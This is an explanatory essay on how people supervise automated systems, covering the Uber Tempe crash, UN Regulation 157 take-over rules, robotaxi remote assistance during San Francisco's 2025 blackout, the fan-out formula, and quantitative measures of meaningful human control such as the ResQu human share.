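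The same problem can arise in a test car, even when the operator's job is to watch it. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the person in the driver's seat had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, the road was dry, and street lamps lit it.

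Fortune (2018), citing investigators' preliminary findings, reported that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It did not determine that emergency braking was necessary until 1.3 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking was disabled. Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian was not designed to automatically brake in an emergency* reports that the operator began to steer less than a second before impact and did not brake until after the collision. The car was traveling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

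The final investigation found that the critical moment came slightly later. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely and avoid a collision. The system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

At a steady 39 mph, a car covers about 105 meters in six seconds and 21 meters in 1.2 seconds. With hard braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 22 meters to stop. The last moment to start braking was therefore about 1.2 seconds before impact, roughly when the software detected the danger. An operator warned at that moment could not have stopped the car in time.

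A driver who saw Herzberg when the sensors detected her would have had nearly five seconds to start braking. That is longer than the average take-over time, so an alert driver could probably have prevented the death if Herzberg was visible from that distance. The operator could act as a safeguard only while watching the road continuously. Flemisch and colleagues place the operator's complacency and the difficulty of controlling the car at the core of the investigation.

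IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reports that investigators faulted the operator, lax corporate governance and limited public oversight. Uber had relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but the software could not identify a danger early enough to help.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which let a driver look away from the road under certain conditions. It took effect on January 22, 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. Much of the regulation sets out what the car must do before, during and after a request for the driver to take over.

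While the system is active, it must drive and handle all situations, including failures, without endangering anyone, according to a copy of the rules published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. When the driver must take over again, the system issues a *transition demand*. Any built-in screen that the driver is using for something other than driving must then switch off automatically. If the driver does not respond appropriately, the car must be able to stop itself. The driver can override the system at any time.

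Switching off the screen removes one distraction and alerts the driver that something has changed. It doesn't prevent the driver from holding a phone, which lengthened take-over by more than a second in the experiments. The requirement to stop is more important because it protects drivers who are asleep or ill as well as those who are slow to respond.

The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect on January 4, 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Bazilinskyy and colleagues explain that the higher speed is only for systems that can change lanes during a *minimum risk maneuver*, in which the car tries to reach a safe state by itself. A car that stops in a fast lane may save its driver from one crash but cause another, because it becomes an obstacle like the Honda stopped in the center lane in San Antonio.

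Even at the higher speed, the systems may operate only on roads with controlled access and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Bazilinskyy and colleagues list bad weather, road works, tunnels, merging traffic and darkness among the conditions that lead to a take-over request. The driver may have to take over several times on an ordinary trip.

### Cars that let the driver look away in 2026

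In December 2021, Mercedes's Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system approved in Europe. But by 2026, according to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, some manufacturers had paused their Level 3 systems because of low demand, expensive hardware and narrow conditions of use. At least some described the pause as temporary and planned either to bring Level 3 back or to move directly to Level 4, where nobody has to take over.

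The regulation remains in force and now also covers heavy vehicles. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes an active lane keeping system as in primary control of the car on motorway-type roads.

A separate UN regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which help with driving but do not take it over. According to the version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver remains responsible and the assistance must not impair the driver's control. At the other extreme, EU rules exempt fully automated vehicles from the requirement to monitor whether a driver is available. The law thus distinguishes cars that need a driver's constant attention, those that need a driver on request and those that need no driver. But it cannot ensure that drivers in the first kind of car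 behave differently from drivers in the second.

People can keep watching the road even when they are free to look away. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in the Netherlands. Each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and pedals, behind a screen showing the road. A hidden driver controlled the car in place of an automated system, and the assessors knew this beforehand. Although they were free to look away, they generally kept watching the traffic, stayed physically ready and tried to anticipate problems. Several wanted to know why the car was asking them to take over.

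A careful driver might behave this way, and it would make take-overs much safer. But these were eight experts on a short trip. Their job is to judge other people's driving, and the researchers had asked them to describe what they noticed. Ordinary owners may behave very differently after a year. If drivers have to keep watching to be safe, a Level 3 car also gives them little advantage over a Level 2 car.

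### When a person can be the fallback

A request to take over works best for problems the car can foresee. If a highway exit is two kilometers away, the car can ask early, wait until the driver has looked around, ask again, and stop somewhere safe if the driver doesn't respond. A slow response then causes some inconvenience, but safety depends on the car's ability to keep driving until the driver is ready, and to stop if the driver never responds.

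The car has to respond to a sudden hazard by itself. A driver who is reading a book cannot reach a considered decision in one second, however well trained, and only a driver who was already watching has a chance. Silent failures also require a driver who is already watching, because the car cannot alert the driver to a fault it has not detected. A manufacturer that relies on the driver in these cases has to show that drivers still keep watching after months of use. If it cannot, it needs a second system that detects the fault and brings the car to a safe state.

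Some machines cannot reach a safe state quickly. A car can often pull over, but an airliner has to keep flying until it can land. Aircraft therefore still need people as a fallback, and designers have to give them time in other ways, for example by keeping the aircraft stable while the crew works out what has happened. Time alone may not be enough. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes, far longer than any driver in the take-over experiments, but did not work out that the aircraft had stalled.

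Driverless taxis don't have to hand control to someone in the car, but they can still have to hand it to remote staff, who may be looking after several vehicles at once.

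## How many systems one person can supervise

Someone who looks after several vehicles may be busy with one when another needs help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offer a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person last paid attention to it. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to put it right. The number of robots, which they call *fan-out*, is

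number of systems = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works for 90 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it works, the person can help three others, so one person can supervise four robots. If the person first has to catch up on each robot's situation, and helping each one therefore takes 45 seconds, the person can help only two others in the 90 seconds and so can supervise three robots.

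Neglect time depends on the robot, its surroundings and its user. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it stops. A camera that lets it steer around trees would lengthen its neglect time. Driving more slowly would too, but it wouldn't help the robot arrive sooner. Users who distrust a robot shorten its neglect time by stepping in earlier than they need to.

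Interaction time is harder to measure because the person spends most of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many one person can keep active, then use the formula to calculate the effort each robot takes.

### Why the real number is lower

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four steps: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. They expect the second step to set the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. The first two steps also take longer as the number of robots grows. Software can choose the robot, but the person may then not know why it needs attention. The software may also choose badly. For example, a security system that shows a guard the cameras with the most movement will show moving trees during a windstorm.

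More autonomy can make each interaction longer, because the robot asks for help only with hard problems and the person has had more time to lose track of what the robot is doing.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Systems per person |
|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 30 s | 4 |
| 180 s | 30 s | 7 |
| 180 s | 45 s | 5 |
| 180 s | 90 s | 3 |

Doubling neglect time could raise the number of systems one person can supervise from four to seven. If interactions also become three times as long, the number falls from four to three.

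The formula also leaves out queues. If four robots that each work for 90 seconds and then need 30 seconds of help all stop together, the last one waits 90 seconds for help. Ordinary variation also causes delays. If both times vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory), a robot's average wait is about 31 seconds, longer than the help takes. On average, only 2.4 of the four robots are working, where the formula implies three. The supervisor is still idle about a fifth of the time, so a supervisor who does not look overworked may be responsible for too many machines.

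M. L. Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied these delays in simulations of one operator supervising several uncrewed aircraft. In a presentation of their work, Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) explain that an aircraft may wait while the operator understands and solves its problem, while the operator is busy with other aircraft, or while the operator has not yet responded to a new situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including these waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing awareness of the situation.

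They also tested *management by exception*, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects. Although this should shorten both the queue and the interactions, slow awareness alone reduced capacity by 36%. That would lower a predicted capacity of ten aircraft to about six, and the 67% reduction would lower it to about three. These percentages come from simulations of identical aircraft operating independently, so they don't reliably predict the exact loss in other settings. In practice, the ratio has ranged from two or three operators for one robot to one operator for 12–16 robots.

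The formula's most dangerous assumption is that machines need help independently of one another. Machines that run the same software in the same city can all run into the same problem at once, and neglect time measured on normal days is then a poor predictor of how much help they will need.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to help the cars from a distance. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's testing rules, separates two jobs. A *remote assistant* gives a car information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. The distinction affects how many cars one person can supervise, because a remote driver has to attend to one car continuously.

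In early 2026, seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Nearly all limit these staff to giving advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, explained that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. According to Waymo's letter, its assistants wait in a pool and answer requests as they arrive, usually within seconds, rather than watching particular cars. The car can reject their advice. Specially trained Waymo staff can also use a tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla goes further and lets staff take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and with a limit of 10 mph, according to its letter.

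Waymo treats its ratio of staff to cars as confidential, but it has disclosed enough for a rough estimate. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 cars. The number of cars each assistant covers is probably lower, since some cars are always parked or charging. Human Progress, a website, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the requirement.

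Waymo's figures also show that its assistants have too little time per ride to be driving the cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of only about 106 seconds on each ride.

An assistant can serve 43 cars only if each car's neglect time is at least 42 times its interaction time. If a request takes 30 seconds of attention, a car has to run for at least 21 minutes between requests. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the cars do this. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all refused to say. Waymo argued that the raw number would be misleading because its cars resolve most of their questions before an assistant replies.

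### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above the usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

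Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops.

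According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the delayed Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The same event also filled the queue for Waymo's first-responder hotline. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

The fan-out formula shows how a staffing level that works every day can suddenly fail. Suppose the blackout cut neglect time from 21 minutes to two, because the cars kept meeting dark signals, while each request still took 30 seconds. An assistant who could serve 43 cars could now serve five. Seventy assistants could serve 350, including those in other cities. These times are invented, but no plausible number of spare staff would make up for a drop this large.

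The cars may have asked for more help than they needed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Requests that staff can easily handle from a small fleet can overwhelm them as the fleet grows. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

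Stopping to wait for advice is a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet street, but it is much less safe when hundreds of cars do it in the same district. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the company can also tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars don't have to send a request at each dark light. One message then replaces hundreds of interactions. This is better than hiring enough people to answer every car, but a mistaken message would also reach every car, and the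 approach only works for kinds of events that someone has foreseen. On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move work to another center or make fewer cars available, according to its letter to Markey. This applies matching to a whole fleet, since the amount of autonomous driving depends on how much help people can give. It works best when demand for help rises gradually. In San Francisco, Waymo decided to suspend service nearly an hour after requests surged, and the cars already on the road still needed somewhere to go.

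### What regulators ask for

After the blackout, Cummings argued that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California adopted new rules in April 2026, after several years of work. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials order cars out of an area, a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff.

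A limit on response time is more useful than a fixed ratio of staff to cars. The right ratio changes whenever the software improves or the power fails, while a time limit directly requires the quick response an ambulance crew needs. But a company could meet the limit on every ordinary day and miss it in the next blackout, so regulators would have to test the company with a simulated surge in requests for help.

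Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilized in a traffic lane, how long it stayed there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at once. The last item would reveal shared faults. But the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines immobilization as a stop that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. Most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco would not count, because the cars drove on by themselves. The utilities regulator's separate two-minute measure does include them. The motor vehicle department can now also order a company to reduce its fleet, hours or area. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

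Senator Markey's office found that no federal standards cover remote assistance, and he planned a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, reporting, and *latency*, the delay in sending information between car and assistant. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. Such delays matter a great deal for remote driving, but for advice to a stopped car, the time an assistant takes to become free and understand the scene matters far more. An average of a few seconds doesn't show how long this would take on the worst evening of the year.

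Remote assistants' answers have to be correct as well as quick. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant who was there to resolve the car's uncertainty gave it incorrect information. All the companies had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car did not catch the error.

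### One pilot at the controls

Airliners already have more than one pilot each, so for airlines the question is whether fewer people can supervise one machine. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations*, in which one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A longer-term proposal is to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

The case for the first proposal is that cruising is usually quiet and the autopilot does most of the flying. In the formula's terms, an airliner at altitude has a long neglect time, so one pilot seems more than enough. A pilot who has slept properly may also be more alert for the landing.

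But fan-out measures only how much work there is. A second pilot shares the work, but also checks what the first one does and can take over if the first becomes ill or falls asleep. A study of the proposal, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025, could not sufficiently show that flying with one pilot at the controls would be as safe as flying with two in present-day cockpits. Its concerns included workload, the loss of cross-checking, a pilot becoming incapacitated or drowsy while alone, and toilet breaks.

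A pilot who has been asleep is slow to take over. People think less clearly for a while after waking, an effect called *sleep inertia*, which was another of EASA's concerns. The pilot would also have to reach the seat and work out what has gone wrong, and there may be nobody able to explain it. On Air France flight 447, the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and he returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later. The aircraft had already stalled by then, although two other pilots had been at the controls throughout.

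Better automation could make the arrangement safer if it reliably detected that a pilot was incapacitated and kept the aircraft stable until the other pilot was fully awake. The aircraft would then have to operate by itself for several minutes in an emergency, which is much harder than doing so during an uneventful cruise.

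## Measuring how much control the human has

During an uneventful cruise, a pilot may sit at the controls for hours without affecting the flight. An inspector can confirm that a qualified pilot was in the seat and could have disconnected the autopilot at any moment, but neither fact shows how much the pilot influenced the flight.

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined three crashes in which the driver could steer or brake at any time. One was the Uber crash in Tempe. The other two involved Teslas on Autopilot. One hit a truck trailer in Florida in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, and the other hit a parked police car in California in 2018. Calvert and colleagues asked whether the crashes met the condition of tracing, which requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. They doubted that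 the drivers could judge their own ability to react. The manufacturers knew the cars' limits, but many companies used disclaimers to shield themselves from blame.

An analysis like this comes after the crash and determines whether the human had meaningful control, but not how much. Designers who want to compare two arrangements beforehand need a numerical measure of control.

### The person's share of the outcome

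Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of how much an outcome depends on the person. It is based on how well an observer could predict the outcome from the machine's output alone. If the observer could predict it perfectly, the person contributed nothing, and the measure rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

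The calculation uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when an outcome is certain and 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. (The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible outcome.) If *Y* is the machine's output and *Z* is what finally happens, then

human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once an observer knows the machine's output, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. It measures what the person actually contributes, which may differ greatly from the duty someone assigned to them.

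Suppose a machine recommends "engage" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the person departs from each recommendation equally often. The final outcome is then "engage" half the time, so the total uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. If the person departs from the advice 20% of the time, the uncertainty remaining once the recommendation is known is −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8), or 0.72 bits, and the human share is 0.72.

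| How often the person departs from the advice | Human share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |

The share is not a percentage of decisions. Someone with a share of 0.29 has changed only one decision in 20.

### A weapon whose operator has the final word

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that finds objects and classifies each one as a target or not. The operator sees this classification, has some separate information about the object, and makes the final choice. One object in five is a real target. Douer and Meyer assume an ideal operator who knows exactly how well the machine classifies objects and weighs both sources of information correctly.

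The result depends mainly on how well each partner can tell targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average reading from a target and the average reading from anything else. When the averages are 1 standard deviation apart, the readings overlap so much that a detector with a neutral threshold is right only about 69% of the time. At 2.3, it is right about 87% of the time.

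| Machine's detection ability compared with the operator's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, both poor | 0.6–0.8 |
| Equal, both good | 0.4–0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator has the final word in every row. Whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it makes no difference, as long as the operator has time to do either. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, and that requiring a human in the loop can therefore be misleading. Their weapon would have complied with the US and British policies of the time.

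An ideal operator working with a much better detector should nearly always follow it, so a low share doesn't mean that the operator is careless. The share rises if the operator and the designers want different things, for example if the operator worries far more than the designers did about hitting civilians. When the machine is three times as able as the operator, a large difference of this kind raises the share from under 10% to 40–50%, because the machine's advice no longer serves the operator's aims.

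Designers can also have the person contribute something the machine lacks, as in Shneiderman's pain pump, where only the patient knows how much it hurts. If that isn't possible, Douer and Meyer see a choice between letting the machine work without an operator and limiting its autonomy. Keeping an operator without limiting the machine's autonomy may leave a person there only to satisfy a regulation. That person could easily end up in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for outcomes they hardly influenced.

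### Calculated, measured and felt influence

Because real operators are not ideal, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the calculated share with what people did and how they felt about it. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, viewing rectangles of varying height and rejecting the "defective" ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed whether a machine had classified the rectangle as defective. For half the students, the heights of the defective and intact rectangles overlapped more, which made the task harder. Every student made 100 decisions with a poor machine and 100 with a good one, then answered questions about their own contribution.

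In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two good machines. One was set to match the students' priorities. The other's designers had, in effect, set its threshold very low to avoid missing defects, so it flagged 65% of the intact items.

| Student's ability | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
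| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six averages, the calculated share correlated with the measured share at 0.98, and the measured share correlated with felt contribution at 0.94. The model therefore predicted very well which arrangements would give people more influence. It was much less accurate about how low that influence would go. The measured share never fell below 43%, even where the model predicted 12%.

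The students behind that gap overestimated their own ability. When their ability was poor and the machine was good, they overruled it far too often. This gave them more influence than an ideal operator would have had, and they did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

These participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task, and the screen showed them after every decision whether they had been right. People who supervise real machines seldom get such feedback, so their sense of control may be less accurate. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 24 people drove a partly self-steering car in a simulator. On each automated drive, the car failed to recognize a motorcycle and steered toward it without warning the driver. The researchers expected drivers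 who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the group was small and similar in background, but the results are still a good reason not to accept a survey of satisfied drivers as evidence of control.

### Influence without good judgment

In the engage-or-hold example, a person who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a share of 1, the highest possible. The share measures influence, and a coin toss can influence whether a weapon fires. To see what the share leaves out, suppose the machine makes 1,000 recommendations, half of them "engage", and 50 are wrong. Four supervisors handle them differently, but each overrules "engage" and "hold" recommendations equally often.

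| Supervisor | Human share | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules 50 cases, 40 of them rightly | 0.29 | 20 |
| Overrules 50 cases at random | 0.29 | About 95 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 1 | About 500 |

A supervisor who catches most of the errors has the same share of control as one who overrules at random. A person who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would have a share of 0, since an observer could predict every outcome from the advice. For someone who refused every attack, the share would be undefined, because the outcome is never uncertain and the formula divides zero by zero. Approval rates, including those of people who use AI agents, are also limited as a measure of control. A high rate may mean that the person isn't checking, or that the machine is usually right.

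The calculation also assumes stable conditions. If a supervisor's skill fades over a year, or a software update improves the machine, the year's average describes neither the beginning nor the end. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it settles. The formula requires only records of what the machine advised and what happened. The predictions for the weapon require much more, including an operator who knows the machine's quality, which few drivers do. These predictions also ignore time, so the share is the same whether an operator has one second or an hour to decide.

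An average is of little use to someone investigating a single accident. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorized trading after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Many warning systems give so many false alarms that ignoring one can be sensible. They therefore propose two further scores for a single decision. One shows how much of the information behind it came from the person. The other, *reasonability*, compares the expected value of the person's choice with that of the best choice available:

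reasonability = *e*^(value of the choice made) / *e*^(value of the best choice)

In their example, a machine reports a problem. Based on the report alone, the probability of a real problem is 72%. Based on the person's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. A correct decision earns 10 points, acting on a false alarm loses 10, and missing a real problem loses 20. Acting on the report therefore has an expected value of −8.4 points, and ignoring it has an expected value of 7.6. The person ignores it, and the problem turns out to be real. The person supplied 79% of the information, so the outcome was largely due to them, but the decision has a reasonability of 1 because it was the right choice given what they knew.

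This solves the problem of the coin, which would have chosen to act half the time, because acting has a reasonability of almost 0. But the scale is partly arbitrary. If the same payoffs were written as 1, −1 and −2, the reasonability of acting would rise to 0.20, even though the decision would be the same. Someone also has to put a number on each outcome, which is awkward when one of them is a death.

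### Scoring who is able to exercise control

Calvert and co-authors scored the people involved instead of their decisions. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, called the *evaluation cascade*, which tests the tracing condition. Evaluators rate each person in the chain of design and use on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score, for exercising operational control, being involved, understanding and being able to use the system, and understanding their own moral responsibility for it. They take the highest rating in each of these four categories, and the lowest of those four ratings is the final score, so a strength in one category cannot make up for a weakness in another.

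In a trial on a car that either a human or a computer could drive, the ratings were 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5. People could operate the car without difficulty, but nobody properly understood both how the system would behave in practice and what they would have to answer for. In a discussion group that Santoni de Sio and colleagues also report, Dutch driving examiners complained that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

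The cascade covers people, such as engineers, whose influence the human share would not count. However, the ratings are subjective, and a hypothetical example shows a flaw in the rule for combining them.

| | Driver | Engineer | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises operational control | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Is involved | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Understands the system | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Understands their responsibility | 5 | 1 | 5 |

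The car gets a perfect 5, although the driver doesn't understand it and the engineer doesn't expect to answer for it. Tracing requires one person who has both kinds of understanding. Evaluators could correct the score by first taking the lower of each person's two ratings for understanding, which would give both people here, and the car, a 1.

The cascade does not test tracking, which is whether the machine responds to the right human reasons. The *CARE-Drive* framework (2026) tests this in AI models that make driving decisions by checking whether their decisions respond systematically when evaluators give them explicit human reasons. It does not test whether the person in the car could correct the model.

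### Whether the person improves the result

None of these scores shows whether the system works better with the person than without. Many experiments have measured this by testing people alone, an AI system alone, and both together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of these experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for the studies and extract the results. The figures below are differences in performance, in standard deviations.

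| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise that its system helps people, even if its customers would get better results from the person or the AI alone.

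How well a human and an AI perform together depends largely on which is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments found both patterns using the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The students who overruled a good machine too often fit this explanation.

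This is a problem for the usual arrangement, in which the machine recommends and a person decides. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, and that only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. They also checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

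Average accuracy can hide the value of a safety supervisor, whose job is to prevent rare but serious errors. Suppose a machine alone makes 100 minor errors and two fatal ones in 10,000 decisions, and adding a person raises the minor errors to 150 but prevents both deaths. Overall accuracy falls, yet almost anyone would prefer the combination. Few experiments in which people judge reviews or pictures can detect such a benefit. These experiments also provide little evidence about how supervisors perform after years of working with a system.

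### What a regulator could measure today

Where people approve or reject a machine's recommendations many times a day, a regulator could require the operator's company to record each recommendation and what the person did with it. These records are enough to calculate the human share, but estimating it well takes long records when people rarely depart from the recommendations. If a supervisor overrules 10 of 1,000 recommendations, the true share could be anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.13 because of chance alone.

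The share is most useful as a warning. If it is close to 0, the company should have to show that its supervisors would notice a mistake. It could plant errors in a simulator, where the right answer is known, and count both the errors that supervisors catch and the correct recommendations they overrule. The company should do this without warning the supervisors, and repeat the test after months of use. Running the same cases without the supervisor would show whether supervision helps.

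The human share is hard to apply to a system like BlueCruise because driving does not produce a clear list of recommendations. But researchers can stage silent failures in a simulator or on a closed track, as George and colleagues did with the motorcycle, and record how many drivers respond in time. To assess people other than the driver, a regulator can question whoever the manufacturer names to satisfy the tracing condition.

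A regulator would still have to decide how much control is enough for each use. Even before it decides, a company that counts a human supervisor as a safeguard should at least have to show that the supervisor prevents more harm than they cause.

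## Adjusting autonomy while the system runs

A supervisor who is usually effective may be nearly asleep at three in the morning. A fixed level of automation can't adjust for this, so some designers let the level change during operation. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the goal as "just the right amount of automation at all times". The machine does less when the operator has little to do and more when the operator is busy.

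To achieve this, the system has to keep repeating five steps:

1. Estimate the person's state.
2. Estimate what the situation demands.
3. Compare the two.
4. Change the level of automation if they do not match.
5. Confirm that the other partner has taken on its new part.

Any of these steps can go wrong. Suppose a car is steering itself along a highway toward roadworks in the rain. It estimates the driver's state by tracking their eyes with a camera, but the driver may look at something without noticing it. It estimates the demands from a map, a rain sensor and the density of the traffic. This estimate leaves out any hazard the car fails to recognize, and those are the hazards for which it most needs the driver.

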